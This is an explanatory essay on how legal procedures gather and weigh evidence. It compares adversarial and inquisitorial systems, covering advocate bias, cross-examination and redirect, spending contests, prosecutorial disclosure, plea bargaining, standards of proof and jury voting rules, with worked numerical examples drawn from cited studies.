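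Advocates passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, while neutrals passed on nearly the same mixture they had found. The researchers then paired students to see what a judge would have received from both lawyers together.

| Lawyers | Split of the facts they found | Split of the facts they presented |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutrals | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Two neutrals | 25–75 | 25–75 |
| Two advocates | 50–50 | 50–50 |
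| Two advocates | 25–75 | 36–64 |
| One advocate, one neutral (advocate's share first) | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One advocate, one neutral | 25–75 | 33–67 |
| One advocate, one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |

The judge would have received between 18 and 20 different facts on average under every arrangement, with no reliable difference between the arrangements. Partisanship changed the mix of facts but did not increase their number.

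The extra searching is enough to explain why two advocates turned a 25–75 split into about 36–64. Students with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average when they faced another advocate, and about 7 of those facts helped them. Students with the stronger case bought 17, and about 13 helped them. If each side presents only the facts that help it, the judge sees 7 against 13, a split of 35–65.

Lind and colleagues argue that this tilt towards the weaker side protects against sampling error. Suppose the evidence as a whole is evenly balanced, but the first witnesses anyone finds happen to be Zemp's friends. Two neutral lawyers would pass this lopsided sample on to the judge. An advocate for Adams would see that his side was losing and keep looking for witnesses.

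The researchers also acknowledge that if 25–75 is an accurate picture of all the evidence, the judge will underestimate the stronger side's case. The experiment cannot show whether such a split is more often accurate or misleading, because the researchers chose the split themselves. To correct for the tilt, a judge would need to know how hard each side had searched.

The pairs with only one advocate are more worrying, because they favoured the advocate's side whether its case was strong, weak or balanced. This happened because the advocate added only facts that helped that side, while the neutral added facts that helped either side. Lind and colleagues suggest that this could suit a country that always wants to give defendants an advantage. A designer without that aim should avoid pairing an advocate with a neutral.

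### What the students' case left out

The legal scholars Diamond and Zeisel criticised the experiment in a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's collected studies. They objected that each student had one case and could only succeed or fail in it, whereas a real lawyer has many. An overworked public defender whose early findings are bad for a client may bargain for a lighter sentence and spend the time saved on a client with better prospects. If so, the extra effort that produced the tilt would disappear, or even go to the stronger cases.

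Advocates presented slightly more facts unfavourable to their own side when they faced another advocate than when they faced a neutral. Lind and colleagues thought that strongly motivated students had misread some bad facts as good ones. Diamond and Zeisel suggested instead that the students expected an opposing advocate to reveal the bad facts anyway and wanted to mention them first, as defence lawyers often do with a client's criminal record.

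They objected mainly that the research as a whole compared procedures more extreme than any real ones, since continental courts also rely on lawyers to suggest most of the evidence.

Damaška (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, mainly criticized an earlier experiment by the same group, in which student judges heard fifty statements of fact from either one presenter or two. He objected that an inquisitorial judge questions witnesses himself, whereas these judges only listened under both procedures. The 1973 experiment has the same problem, because its version of an inquisitorial procedure consists of two lawyers with no stake in the verdict, and nobody investigates on the judge's behalf.

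Damaška also objected that the researchers had no independent standard of truth. Nothing in the case established whether the defendant had acted lawfully, so nobody could say which verdicts were mistaken. The facts were also undisputed, so no witness could lie or adjust his memory to what a lawyer seemed to want. Damaška proposed filming a staged crime, showing the film to witnesses and comparing each judge's findings with the film.

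The 1973 experiment is therefore good evidence that pay changes how people search and what they report, at least when they have a single case and a clear stake in it, but it is much weaker evidence about which procedure finds the truth.

### When the opponent has a clue

Few experiments have compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures as ways of finding facts. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of four. In one of them, Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) measured how well each procedure revealed hidden facts. The inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party knew about the hidden fact (private information), while the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some clue to it (correlated information).

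A likely explanation is that an opponent needs a clue to know what to ask. A business partner who remembers that the company kept a second set of accounts can press the witness about it until evasive answers look suspicious. A stranger injured by the company's product may not know the second set exists. An official who can search the company's offices helps the stranger more than a lawyer who can only question its managers.

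Adversarial and inquisitorial judges may receive different summaries of the same facts. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial judge who sees each party's most favourable piece of evidence and works from the difference between the two, and an inquisitorial judge who uses the average of a sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator is neutral, and neither procedure is always more accurate.

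The midpoint of the two most extreme estimates can sometimes be more accurate than the average of all the estimates. As a simplified example, suppose ten surveyors value the damage to a building. The owner shows the judge the highest valuation, her opponent shows him the lowest, and he awards the midpoint. If the valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere within 20 of the true figure, the midpoint has a typical error (standard deviation) of about 2.5, compared with about 3.7 for the average of all ten.

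Now suppose the valuations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so that most are close to the truth and a few are far off. The typical error is then about 4.3 for the midpoint and 3.2 for the average. Extremes are more informative when an honest valuation can only be wrong by a limited amount. Without that limit, a single freak valuation can move the award a long way, and each party will look for one.

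### Experts who know who hired them

Surveyors and other experts may also change their opinions to suit the party that pays them. Records from real cases show experts leaning towards the side that hired them, but this may be because lawyers choose experts who already agree with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (2016) points out that such field studies cannot establish the cause.

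In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) studied experts whom lawyers had not chosen. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files on sex offenders, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, each expert assessed four offenders with two instruments for judging how dangerous a person is.

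Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means an expert on the prosecution's side would score the same offender higher than one on the defence's side about 73 per cent of the time. The bias was greater on the more subjective instrument, a checklist of psychopathic traits that relies on the expert's own ratings.

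Before scoring the files, each expert had met briefly with a lawyer who posed as working for one side and made remarks typical of that side. The files were identical, so the meeting and the experts' belief that one side had hired them were enough to change some of their scores. Company auditors face a similar temptation because the companies they audit pay them. In two experiments, Simon, Ahn and colleagues (2020, *The Adversarial Mindset*) found that merely assigning people to opposing roles gave them a self-serving view of the dispute. The participants also suspected their opponents of distorting things in the other direction.

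The effect does not appear in every study or every measure. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse. They told each participant to imagine being hired by the defence, the court or the alleged victim's lawyer. The three groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly, but those assigned to the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those assigned to the alleged victim.

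Half the participants had also used a structured method that required them to compare each piece of evidence with several competing explanations in a table. The method made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they stressed. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier pair of experiments in which one attempt to create loyalty to the hiring side, through letters from that side, failed altogether.

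When one side hires a biased expert, the other can hire one biased in the opposite direction. The truth may lie between their opinions, but not necessarily halfway, and a judge who lacks the expertise to assess them has little basis for choosing any other point.

### Choosing between advocates and an investigator

Two advocates are the better choice when the only practical way to reward people for gathering evidence is to base the reward on the decision, and when each side knows enough about the other to ask useful questions. They are also useful when the first evidence found may be unrepresentative, because the losing side has a reason to keep looking. But the evidence the losing side adds will also make a strong case look weaker than it is.

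A neutral investigator is better when only one party knows where the evidence is, or when the investigator's employer can monitor the search and pay for the work itself. Using one also keeps the quality of the search from depending on what each party can afford. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that this advantage can make the inquisitorial procedure better, even though a given level of justice costs less under the adversarial one.

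Paying an investigator correctly does not make him open-minded. Damaška notes that a judge who questions witnesses must study the file beforehand, and so begins with a theory of the case. That theory affects which questions he asks and may make him readier to believe answers that fit it. An investigator who gathers the evidence from the start has even more time to become attached to a theory, and no opponent to argue for another.

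It may also be difficult to find an investigator who wants the truth. A court can appoint a career official and hope that training and professional pride will motivate them to seek it, but it is too early to hope for the same from an AI model. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) argues that a neutral AI investigator would need an incentive to seek the truth, and creating that incentive is the problem that debate is supposed to solve.

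A procedure can also let the parties decide which questions need an expert and have the court choose and pay the expert. If the parties must pay, an intermediary can pass the files to the expert without revealing who sent them. The experts in Murrie and colleagues' experiment all thought they knew which side they were working for, so an expert who doesn't know who is paying should have less reason to favor either side.

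Records of past cases can reveal some failures. If a neutral investigator in the grant example looks for reasons on both sides and reports all she finds, about 9 per cent of her reports should contain reasons for both. If none ever do, she is probably stopping early or throwing evidence away. Where parties hire the experts, a court can send old files to new experts without saying which side supplied the files, and see whether opinions still divide the same way.

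## Giving both sides a fair chance to attack and to answer

Once both sides have presented evidence, each tries to weaken the other's. In a common-law trial, they usually do this by cross-examining witnesses. The side that called the witness can then ask more questions to repair the damage, a step called redirect examination. This exchange can expose false or incomplete evidence, but it can also discredit sound evidence, and the side with more money can usually attack harder.

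### Praise and doubt

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In 1985, Langbein called this claim "nothing more than an article of faith". Frankel warned that a skilful cross-examiner uses tricks to "make a truthful witness look like a liar". Wigmore acknowledged the danger, writing soon after the sentence quoted above that a lawyer "may make the truth appear like falsehood".

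Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, collect these remarks and note how little theory or evidence supports either view. Courts have mostly cited Wigmore's conclusion instead of testing it.

Cross-examination can lead honest witnesses to give up correct answers. In 2003 Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne reported an experiment in which five- and six-year-olds visited a police station and were questioned about it, first in a neutral interview and months later in the style of a cross-examination. Under cross-examination, most of the children changed at least some of their answers, including correct ones as well as mistaken ones. The experiment tested memory rather than deceit, so it cannot show how often the same questions would expose a liar.

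### Why an attack needs an answer

In Fluet and Lanzi's model, people can hide evidence but cannot invent it. In the warehouse case, suppose the owner and the electrician dispute only whether faulty wiring caused the fire, which is as likely as not. There is a fire inspector's report, which points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and in half of all cases there is also a security recording that settles the question. Each side pays to search, and a successful search finds the report and, if there is one, the recording. The owner bears the burden of proof, so she loses if neither side produces evidence.

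Sometimes the owner finds a report that blames the wiring and a recording that clears it, and she shows the judge the report and hides the recording. If the electrician has not found the recording himself, the judge sees the report and no reply, as he would if no recording existed.

The electrician's lawyer can now question the owner to suggest that she is hiding something. Her answers fall on a scale from reassuring to suspicious. Owners with something to hide tend to give more suspicious answers, but honest owners sometimes give them too. The lawyer picks a cut-off on this scale and frames his questions so that the judge learns only which side of the cut-off her answers fall on.

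The lawyer wants as many owners as possible to fail this test, whether or not they are honest. But if nearly everyone failed, the judge would ignore the result. He therefore makes the test harder to pass only until a judge who sees an owner fail thinks her claim is equally likely to be right or wrong. The owner then loses, because she bears the burden of proof.

In one of Fluet and Lanzi's numerical examples, out of 1,000 owners who show a favourable report when the electrician shows nothing, about 828 are hiding nothing and 172 are hiding a recording. The bottom row of the table applies the failure rates for questioning with redirect to these 1,000 owners.

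| | Owners hiding nothing | Owners hiding a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 828 | 172 |
| Fail when there is only cross-examination | 364 (44%) | 146 (85%) |
| Fail when there is also redirect | 40 (5%) | 94 (54%) |

Cross-examination alone catches most of the owners who hide something, but the judge rules against all 510 owners who fail it. The 146 who hid a recording deserve to lose, and so do 109 honest owners who were wrong about the wiring because the inspector's report is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The other 255 were honest and right about the wiring. The judge has therefore corrected 255 wrong verdicts and produced 255 new ones. Before the questioning, all his mistakes in these cases favoured owners, but many now favour electricians.

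In redirect examination, the owner's lawyer asks the question that the electrician's lawyer deliberately avoided in cross-examination. If the owner's answers were only slightly suspicious, the judge now learns this and no longer thinks it likely enough that she hid something. The electrician's lawyer can foresee this, so he gains nothing from such broad questioning and keeps to questions whose results will hold up after the owner's lawyer replies.

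With redirect, the judge rules against only 134 owners, of whom about 106 deserve to lose and 28 do not. The number of owners who get away with hiding a recording rises from 26 to 78, but far fewer honest owners lose a good case. Fluet and Lanzi show that the judge ends up with the same information he would have had if he had impartially chosen from the same questions and asked them himself.

### What questioning does to the search for evidence

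In this example, the threat of questioning also makes both sides search less for evidence. The owner searches less because a favourable report is now less likely to win her the case. The electrician searches less because attacking the owner's report is a substitute for finding the recording. The next table gives the results for this example and for a second example in which questions raise suspicion more easily than they remove it.

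| | Owner finds the evidence | Electrician finds the evidence | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 84% | 41% | 77.4% |
| Second example: cross-examination only | 76% | 13% | 71.7% |
| Second example: both | 83% | 38% | 76.0% |

In Fluet and Lanzi's two examples, cross-examination without redirect makes verdicts clearly worse. Adding redirect undoes most of the harm, but verdicts are at best less than one percentage point more accurate than with no questioning at all, and in the second example they are slightly less accurate. For comparison, a judge who could see all the evidence for himself would be right 85 per cent of the time. Fluet and Lanzi conclude that a procedure should either leave out examination or include a proper chance to reply, which the court itself can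 provide.

Nobody in their model can tell an outright lie, so it leaves out two benefits that matter to defenders of cross-examination. Questioning can break an invented alibi, and it can discourage someone from inventing one. The judge in the model also knows how often honest people fail, and allows for it. The model therefore leaves out the danger that a juror who believes only liars contradict themselves would rule against honest owners even more often.

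A neutral person can also question the witness on a party's behalf. A 2020 federal rule required cross-examination in American colleges' hearings about sexual assault. Opponents argued that it would deter people from reporting assaults, while supporters argued that the accused had a right to it. Under one proposal, the accused would instead submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would ask those most likely to clarify the case.

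### When one side can spend more

Redirect examination helps only if the witness's lawyer has prepared for it, and preparation costs money. The economist Gordon Tullock studied contests in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and Parisi applies the same idea to litigation. If the owner spends *a* and the electrician spends *b*, the owner wins with probability

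*a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose the dispute is worth 100. The owner keeps spending until one more unit would raise her expected winnings by less than one unit, which happens when 100*b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. The electrician stops when 100*a*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. Both conditions hold when each side spends 25. Together they spend half the value of the case, and each has an even chance of winning, as they would if neither had spent anything. The waste grows with more rivals for the same award. Parisi calculates that *N* rivals together spend (*N* − 1)/*N* of its value, so five would spend 80 per cent.

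Parisi treats some of this spending as useful, since each side's efforts may expose flaws in the other's evidence and so help the judge. But the formula does not include any facts about the fire.

Now suppose the owner can afford to spend only 4. The electrician's best reply is to spend 16, and the owner's chance of winning falls to 20 per cent, whether the wiring was faulty or sound.

Being right surely gives a party some advantage in a real court. Suppose the wiring was faulty, and this makes each unit the owner spends count double. Her 4 units now count as 8, but the electrician responds by spending about 20, so her chance of winning rises only to 28 per cent. To reach even odds, she would have to spend 12.5 units, and he would then spend 25.

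### Every fifth murder defendant

How much lawyers matter in real trials is hard to measure, because good lawyers may attract or choose cases they can win. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) largely avoids this problem by studying murder cases in Philadelphia, where about 95 per cent of murder defendants could not afford a lawyer. From April 1993, every fifth such defendant went to the Defender Association, a non-profit organisation of public defenders, and judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. A defendant's place in the queue had nothing to do with the evidence, so the two groups should have been alike on average.

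In cases from 1994 to 2005, Anderson and Heaton found that the public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19 per cent compared with appointed lawyers, the probability of a life sentence by 62 per cent and the expected time in prison by 24 per cent. The total number of charges on which defendants were convicted did not differ, which suggests that many of the defenders' clients went to prison for lesser crimes than murder.

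Earlier studies often found little difference between public defenders and appointed lawyers. Anderson and Heaton also found much smaller effects when they applied those studies' methods to their own cases and ignored the random assignment of lawyers. A designer who simply compares advocates' records may therefore miss a large imbalance.

The defenders had institutional support as well as talent. Each case had two lawyers from a group of about ten experienced specialists, with investigators as needed and staff trained to find reasons for a lighter sentence. The defenders earned salaries and had their own fund for expert witnesses, whereas an appointed lawyer had to ask a judge for permission and money to hire an expert. Judges and lawyers in the city told Anderson and Heaton that the arrangements for appointed lawyers made them less likely to prepare well.

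The study cannot show which verdicts were correct. The defenders may have saved innocent people or helped murderers get lesser convictions. Either way, people facing similar evidence received very different results because of their place in a queue, so some of those results must have been wrong. Anderson had worked for the Defender Association from 1996 to 2004, though in a different unit, and the same comparison from another city would be useful.

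### Evidence that only one side has seen

Even a well-funded defence lawyer cannot question a witness about a document that only the prosecution knows exists. Many legal systems therefore require a party to hand over evidence that hurts its own case. American prosecutors have had this duty, known as the Brady obligation, since the Supreme Court decided *Brady v. Maryland* in 1963. The rule relies on prosecutors' honesty, because they decide what counts as favourable to the accused while also trying to win the case.

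A Missouri court convicted Sandra Hemme of murder in 1985. According to the Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025*, her lawyers never received evidence about crimes that another man, Holman, had committed in the months before and after the killing. When the Innocence Project took up her case, it hoped to test DNA, but almost none of the physical evidence still existed.

The National Registry of Exonerations tracks Americans cleared after a conviction. According to its report for 2025, quoted by Levy (2026) in *April 29; National Registry*, 70 of that year's exonerations, or 72 per cent, involved official misconduct. In 55 of them, officials had failed to disclose evidence that favoured the defence. The Registry also found witness tampering in 42 cases and perjury by an official in 30, and most of the cases involved more than one kind of misconduct. The year before, 70 per cent of exonerations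 involved official misconduct. The Registry's exoneration totals change as researchers find more cases. Its *2024 Annual Report* listed 147 exonerations for 2024, and the following report listed 158.

These figures do not measure the share of all trials in which officials hide evidence. Discovering a hidden document is one of the main ways to overturn a conviction, so cases where this happens are more likely to reach the Registry. But the count leaves out documents that stay hidden.

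A duty to disclose also needs a penalty, as the theory of disclosure predicts. Davis Vanguard's *More Than 600 Death Penalty Cases Overturned because of Prosecutorial Misconduct* (2026) reports that the Death Penalty Information Center, a research organisation, has documented more than 200 capital convictions or death sentences that courts reversed because prosecutors had withheld favourable evidence. The article also reports a study in which courts had found breaches of the *Brady* rule in 10 per cent of the cases reviewed, but the prosecutors who committed them were almost never referred for discipline. Even when courts find misconduct, they often let the conviction stand on the ground that the error was harmless. A prosecutor who withholds evidence therefore risks little more than a retrial.

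Another solution is to stop asking prosecutors to judge which evidence is favourable to the defence. Since 2014, Texas has required them to open most of their file to the defence on request. This removes one temptation to withhold evidence, but the defence still won't see a document that the police never put in the file.

### The trial that never takes place

Most American criminal cases end without any witness facing cross-examination. In the 2022 fiscal year, about 90 per cent of federal criminal defendants pleaded guilty and about 2 per cent went to trial, according to the Pew Research Center. Many of those who pleaded guilty had made a plea bargain, in which the defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter sentence or fewer charges.

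Suppose a prosecutor offers two years in prison, and a conviction at trial would bring twenty. A defendant who cares only about the average time in prison should accept if he thinks a jury is more than 10 per cent likely to convict him. An innocent man who puts the risk at 15 per cent would plead guilty, and so would a guilty man who puts it at 80 per cent. Their pleas don't show which of them is guilty, though a trial usually would have. If the prosecutor can add charges that raise the possible sentence to forty years, such a defendant would accept even at a 6 per cent risk.

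The National Registry of Exonerations has recorded people who pleaded guilty to crimes they did not commit. Alonzo Griffin pleaded guilty to possessing cocaine in Chicago in 2007 and received two years in prison. The authorities cleared him in 2024 on evidence that corrupt police officers had framed him. Willie Gaderson pleaded guilty to a drug offence in Houston in 2016 and was cleared in 2025, when the officer involved in his arrest was linked to misconduct in other cases.

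Refusing a plea bargain is dangerous too. Sherman Townsend, whose case Levy reproduces from the Registry's report, turned one down over a burglary in Minneapolis. A court convicted him in 1998, and the main evidence was a neighbour's statement that he was certain he had seen Townsend running from the house. Townsend later met the neighbour in prison, and the man admitted that he was the burglar. The Registry lists inadequate legal defence among the causes of the conviction.

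Prosecutors also have a weaker duty to disclose evidence before a plea deal. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that before a defendant agrees to plead guilty, the Constitution does not require prosecutors to hand over material that could discredit their witnesses. The defendant must therefore estimate his chances at trial without knowing how well those witnesses would hold up under cross-examination.

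Plea bargaining saves a lot of money, and many of the people who accept a plea are guilty. But trials are a small and unusual share of the decisions an adversarial procedure produces, so judging the procedure by its trials leaves out most of them. In the other cases, the trial matters mainly as a threat, and fear of it can lead people to settle whether or not the trial would have been accurate.

### Giving the judge a larger part

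A judge who investigates can reduce the richer party's advantage. In Parisi's model, the judge gives some weight to his own findings and leaves the rest of the award to the contest between the parties. Suppose he gives each half the weight, and the owner can still afford to spend only 4. The electrician is fighting over 50 instead of 100, so he cuts his spending from 16 to about 10. If the judge correctly finds that the wiring was faulty, the owner can expect an award of about 64, up from 20.

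If the judge wrongly decides that the wiring was sound, she can expect only about 14. She is less exposed to the electrician's money but more exposed to the judge's mistakes. Damaška's warning about a judge who starts with a theory of the case matters more as this weight increases.

Some experimental evidence suggests that hearing opposing presenters can weaken such a theory. Guerra and colleagues report that in the 1972 experiment Damaška criticised, student judges who heard two presenters were less influenced by their initial bias than those who heard one. But these judges only listened, so the experiment did not test whether investigators become more biased by asking their own questions.

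Parisi also describes a saving that the contest formula leaves out. In a common-law civil case, the parties gather most of their evidence before the trial, when they cannot be sure what will matter, so they collect far more than they use. A continental judge holds several hearings and can tell the parties as the case proceeds which facts still seem unclear, so they can stop paying for evidence on the others.

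Richard Posner and Tullock argued over the adversarial and inquisitorial systems in 1988. Tullock defended the inquisitorial system. Posner preferred to let the people who pay for a case and gain from it decide how to conduct it, and he doubted that giving officials more power would help.

In a 2022 experiment, Guerra and colleagues tested how the choice between adversarial and inquisitorial rules affects behaviour before and during a trial. The participants, 234 students in Lausanne, played doctors and patients. A doctor could pay for extra care, which reduced the chance of harming the patient from 50 to 10 per cent. Harm cost the patient 100. At trial, whoever spent more won, except that the party in the right had a head start of 20 under the adversarial rule and 70 under the inquisitorial rule. The larger head start represented a more active judge.

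When players had no option to settle, each spent an average of 53 under the adversarial rule and 41 under the inquisitorial rule, well above the 40 and 15 that theory predicted. In another version, players could first agree on compensation, and they settled 51 per cent of disputes under the adversarial rule and 43.5 per cent under the inquisitorial rule. Those who failed to agree spent more than players who had never had the chance, averaging 75 under the adversarial rule and 51 under the inquisitorial rule. Perhaps the failure made them angry, or perhaps the most stubborn players were the least likely to settle.

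When nobody could settle, doctors also took care more often under the inquisitorial rule, 56 per cent of the time compared with 45 per cent. This difference was no longer statistically significant once Guerra and colleagues allowed for what care cost each doctor. Careful doctors won more of their trials under the inquisitorial rule, but this was nearly built into the experiment, which always gave the larger head start to the party in the right. The results are useful evidence about spending and settlement, but they cannot show that a real investigating judge would know whom to favour.

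In some cases in the experiment by Block and colleagues described earlier, hidden facts never came out. Block and Parker (2004) later analyzed those cases and found that, contrary to Shin's prediction, the inquisitorial judges still decided more accurately than the adversarial judges, who were more inclined to split the stake equally.

### Signs that the contest is uneven

A designer can look for most forms of imbalance without knowing the right answer in every case:

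- Results depend on who the advocate is. The best check is to assign advocates at random, as Philadelphia nearly did, and compare how their clients fare.
- Truthful witnesses often lose the judge's confidence under questioning and never regain it. Test cases with known facts can measure how often this happens, with and without a chance to reply.
- One side hires all the experts, or spends several times as much as the other in cases that are worth the same to both.
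- Important documents come to light only after the verdict, or reach the other side through somebody who had no duty to disclose them.
- People accept a settlement or plea at much the same rate whether the evidence against them is strong or weak.
- Where an official investigates, the final findings nearly always match the theory in the official's first notes, even in cases where much of the evidence arrived later.

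## Who should decide, and how sure must they be?

After both sides have challenged each other's claims and responded, some doubt usually remains, and the judge must decide anyway. Whoever designs the procedure has to choose how sure the judge must be and whether one person or several should decide.

### The price of each mistake

A criminal court can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. Suppose the first mistake is ten times as bad as the second, so that they do 10 units and 1 unit of harm. If the probability of guilt is *p*, convicting does 10(1 − *p*) units of harm on average and acquitting does *p*. Convicting is therefore the less harmful choice when

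10(1 − *p*) < *p*, or *p* > 10/11,

which is about 91 per cent. At 85 per cent, for example, a conviction would do 1.5 units of harm on average and an acquittal only 0.85, so the court should acquit. In general, if a wrongful conviction costs *a* and a wrongful acquittal costs *b*, the standard of proof should be *a*/(*a* + *b*). In the warehouse case, wrongly making the electrician pay is about as bad as wrongly sending the owner away with nothing. The costs are equal, and the standard falls to one half, which is roughly what civil courts use.

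The figure of ten comes from William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* treats his maxim as a reason to attach a heavier penalty to convicting the innocent than to acquitting the guilty. How much heavier it should be is a moral question. Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should be 99 per cent sure of guilt before convicting.

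The ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on the strength of the evidence as well as the standard of proof, so a court with a standard of 10/11 will not necessarily acquit ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts. Suppose that among 1,000 defendants, the evidence makes guilt 95 per cent likely for 600 and 80 per cent likely for 400. The court convicts the 600, of whom 30 are innocent, and acquits the 400, of whom 320 are guilty. That is about eleven wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. If the evidence against the 400 had made guilt only 30 per cent likely, there would have been four wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. You therefore can't tell from this ratio alone whether a court is applying the right standard.

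Convicting all 1,000 in the first example would prevent the 320 wrongful acquittals but add 80 wrongful convictions, and the total harm would rise from 620 to 1,100. Changing the standard only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other, while better evidence can reduce both. The formula also assumes that judges know how sure they ought to be. A judge who feels 95 per cent sure in cases where he is right 80 per cent of the time will convict people who should be acquitted under the formula.

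### Counting votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a group decides better than its members. His jury theorem concerns an odd number of jurors who decide by majority vote between two answers, one of them right. It assumes that the jurors vote for what they believe, that each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and that their mistakes are independent, so one juror's error makes nobody else's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows.

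If three jurors are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. With eleven jurors, that rises to about 75 per cent.

If each juror is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives a majority of eleven jurors a 25 per cent chance of being right, which is worse than one juror alone. Jurors can be this unreliable in some kinds of case, such as those where an honest and confident witness has identified the wrong man.

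Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that in half of all cases every juror follows the same expert, who is right 60 per cent of the time, and that in the other half the jurors judge independently, each with the same 60 per cent accuracy. A jury of eleven then gains only about 8 percentage points over a single juror, compared with 15 if jurors always judged independently, and no jury, however large, can be right more than 80 per cent of the time.

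| Jurors | Each right 60% of the time, independent errors | Each right 60%, all following one expert in half of cases | Each right 40%, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% | 2% |

Real jurors always share some errors because they hear the same witnesses and miss the same undisclosed documents. A panel of AI models trained on much the same text would also share some errors. Test cases with known answers can show how much these errors overlap. If one juror is wrong in 40 per cent of cases and a second is wrong in most of the same ones, the second vote adds little.

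### Why a unanimous jury might convict more innocent people

Many criminal courts require more than a bare majority to convict. Requiring all twelve jurors to agree lets one doubter prevent a conviction, but Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that this rule can fail to protect the innocent if jurors think about when their votes matter.

Suppose a defendant is equally likely at the outset to be guilty or innocent, and each of twelve jurors forms a private impression that is right 80 per cent of the time. All of them want to convict only if guilt is at least 90 per cent likely. They vote once, without talking, and the defendant is convicted only if all twelve vote guilty.

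When a jury must be unanimous to convict, a juror who has the impression that the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if the other eleven all vote guilty. If those eleven were voting on their own impressions, the odds of guilt would be more than a million to one, even after allowing for hers, so she should vote guilty.

But if everyone reasoned like this, all twelve would vote guilty whatever they had seen, and she could learn nothing from their votes. In equilibrium, jurors with an impression of innocence vote guilty about 58 per cent of the time. Each guilty vote then multiplies the odds of guilt by only about 1.39. Eleven of them multiply the odds by 36, and her own impression divides that by 4, leaving odds of 9 to 1. This is exactly the 90 per cent she requires, so she has no reason to prefer either vote.

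Each juror now votes to convict an innocent defendant with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.58, or about 0.66. The chance that all twelve do so is about 0.7 per cent. The table compares this with other rules for the same jury, including the majority of ten that English courts can accept when twelve jurors fail to agree.

| Votes needed to convict | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
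|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 0.39% | 1.9% |
| 10 of 12 | 0.45% | 24.5% |
| 12 of 12 | 0.69% | 65.5% |
| 12 of 12, if all jurors voted on their own impressions | Almost none | 93.1% |

Juries convict more innocent defendants and acquit more guilty ones when they must be unanimous than when a vote of seven to five is enough. Under the unanimity rule, enlarging the jury from six to twelve raises the share of innocent defendants convicted from 0.53 to 0.69 per cent.

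### What changes when jurors talk

Real jurors discuss the case before they vote. Suppose the twelve in the example honestly shared their impressions. If seven pointed to guilt and five to innocence, the odds of guilt would be 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent, and everyone would agree to convict. If the impressions were split six to six, everyone would agree to acquit. A jury that had to be unanimous would therefore make exactly as few mistakes as one that needed only seven votes.

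When a real jury cannot agree, the trial usually ends without a verdict rather than in an acquittal, and the prosecution may try again. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added discussion to one version of the model and mistrials to another. He found general conditions under which jurors do best to vote sincerely. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

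Once a mistrial is possible, the doubting juror's vote matters in two situations. If the other eleven vote guilty, her guilty vote turns a mistrial into a conviction, and if they all vote not guilty, it turns an acquittal into a mistrial. When the others vote sincerely, the second situation is four times as likely as the first, because her own impression suggests innocence. Voting guilty against that impression would therefore usually do harm.

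Relying on mistrials alone would be expensive, however, because these twelve jurors would fail to agree about 93 per cent of the time if they voted on their impressions without talking. They therefore have to reach most verdicts through discussion, which depends on jurors being honest with each other.

Jurors can most easily be honest with each other when they want the same standard of proof. Suppose one juror is secretly willing to convict at a 40 per cent probability of guilt. She thinks the defendant looks innocent, but by saying the opposite she can make a six-to-six split look like seven to five for guilt. The others would then convict, believing the probability of guilt is 94 per cent when it is really 50. A court may therefore make jurors' discussion more honest by explaining the standard of proof clearly.

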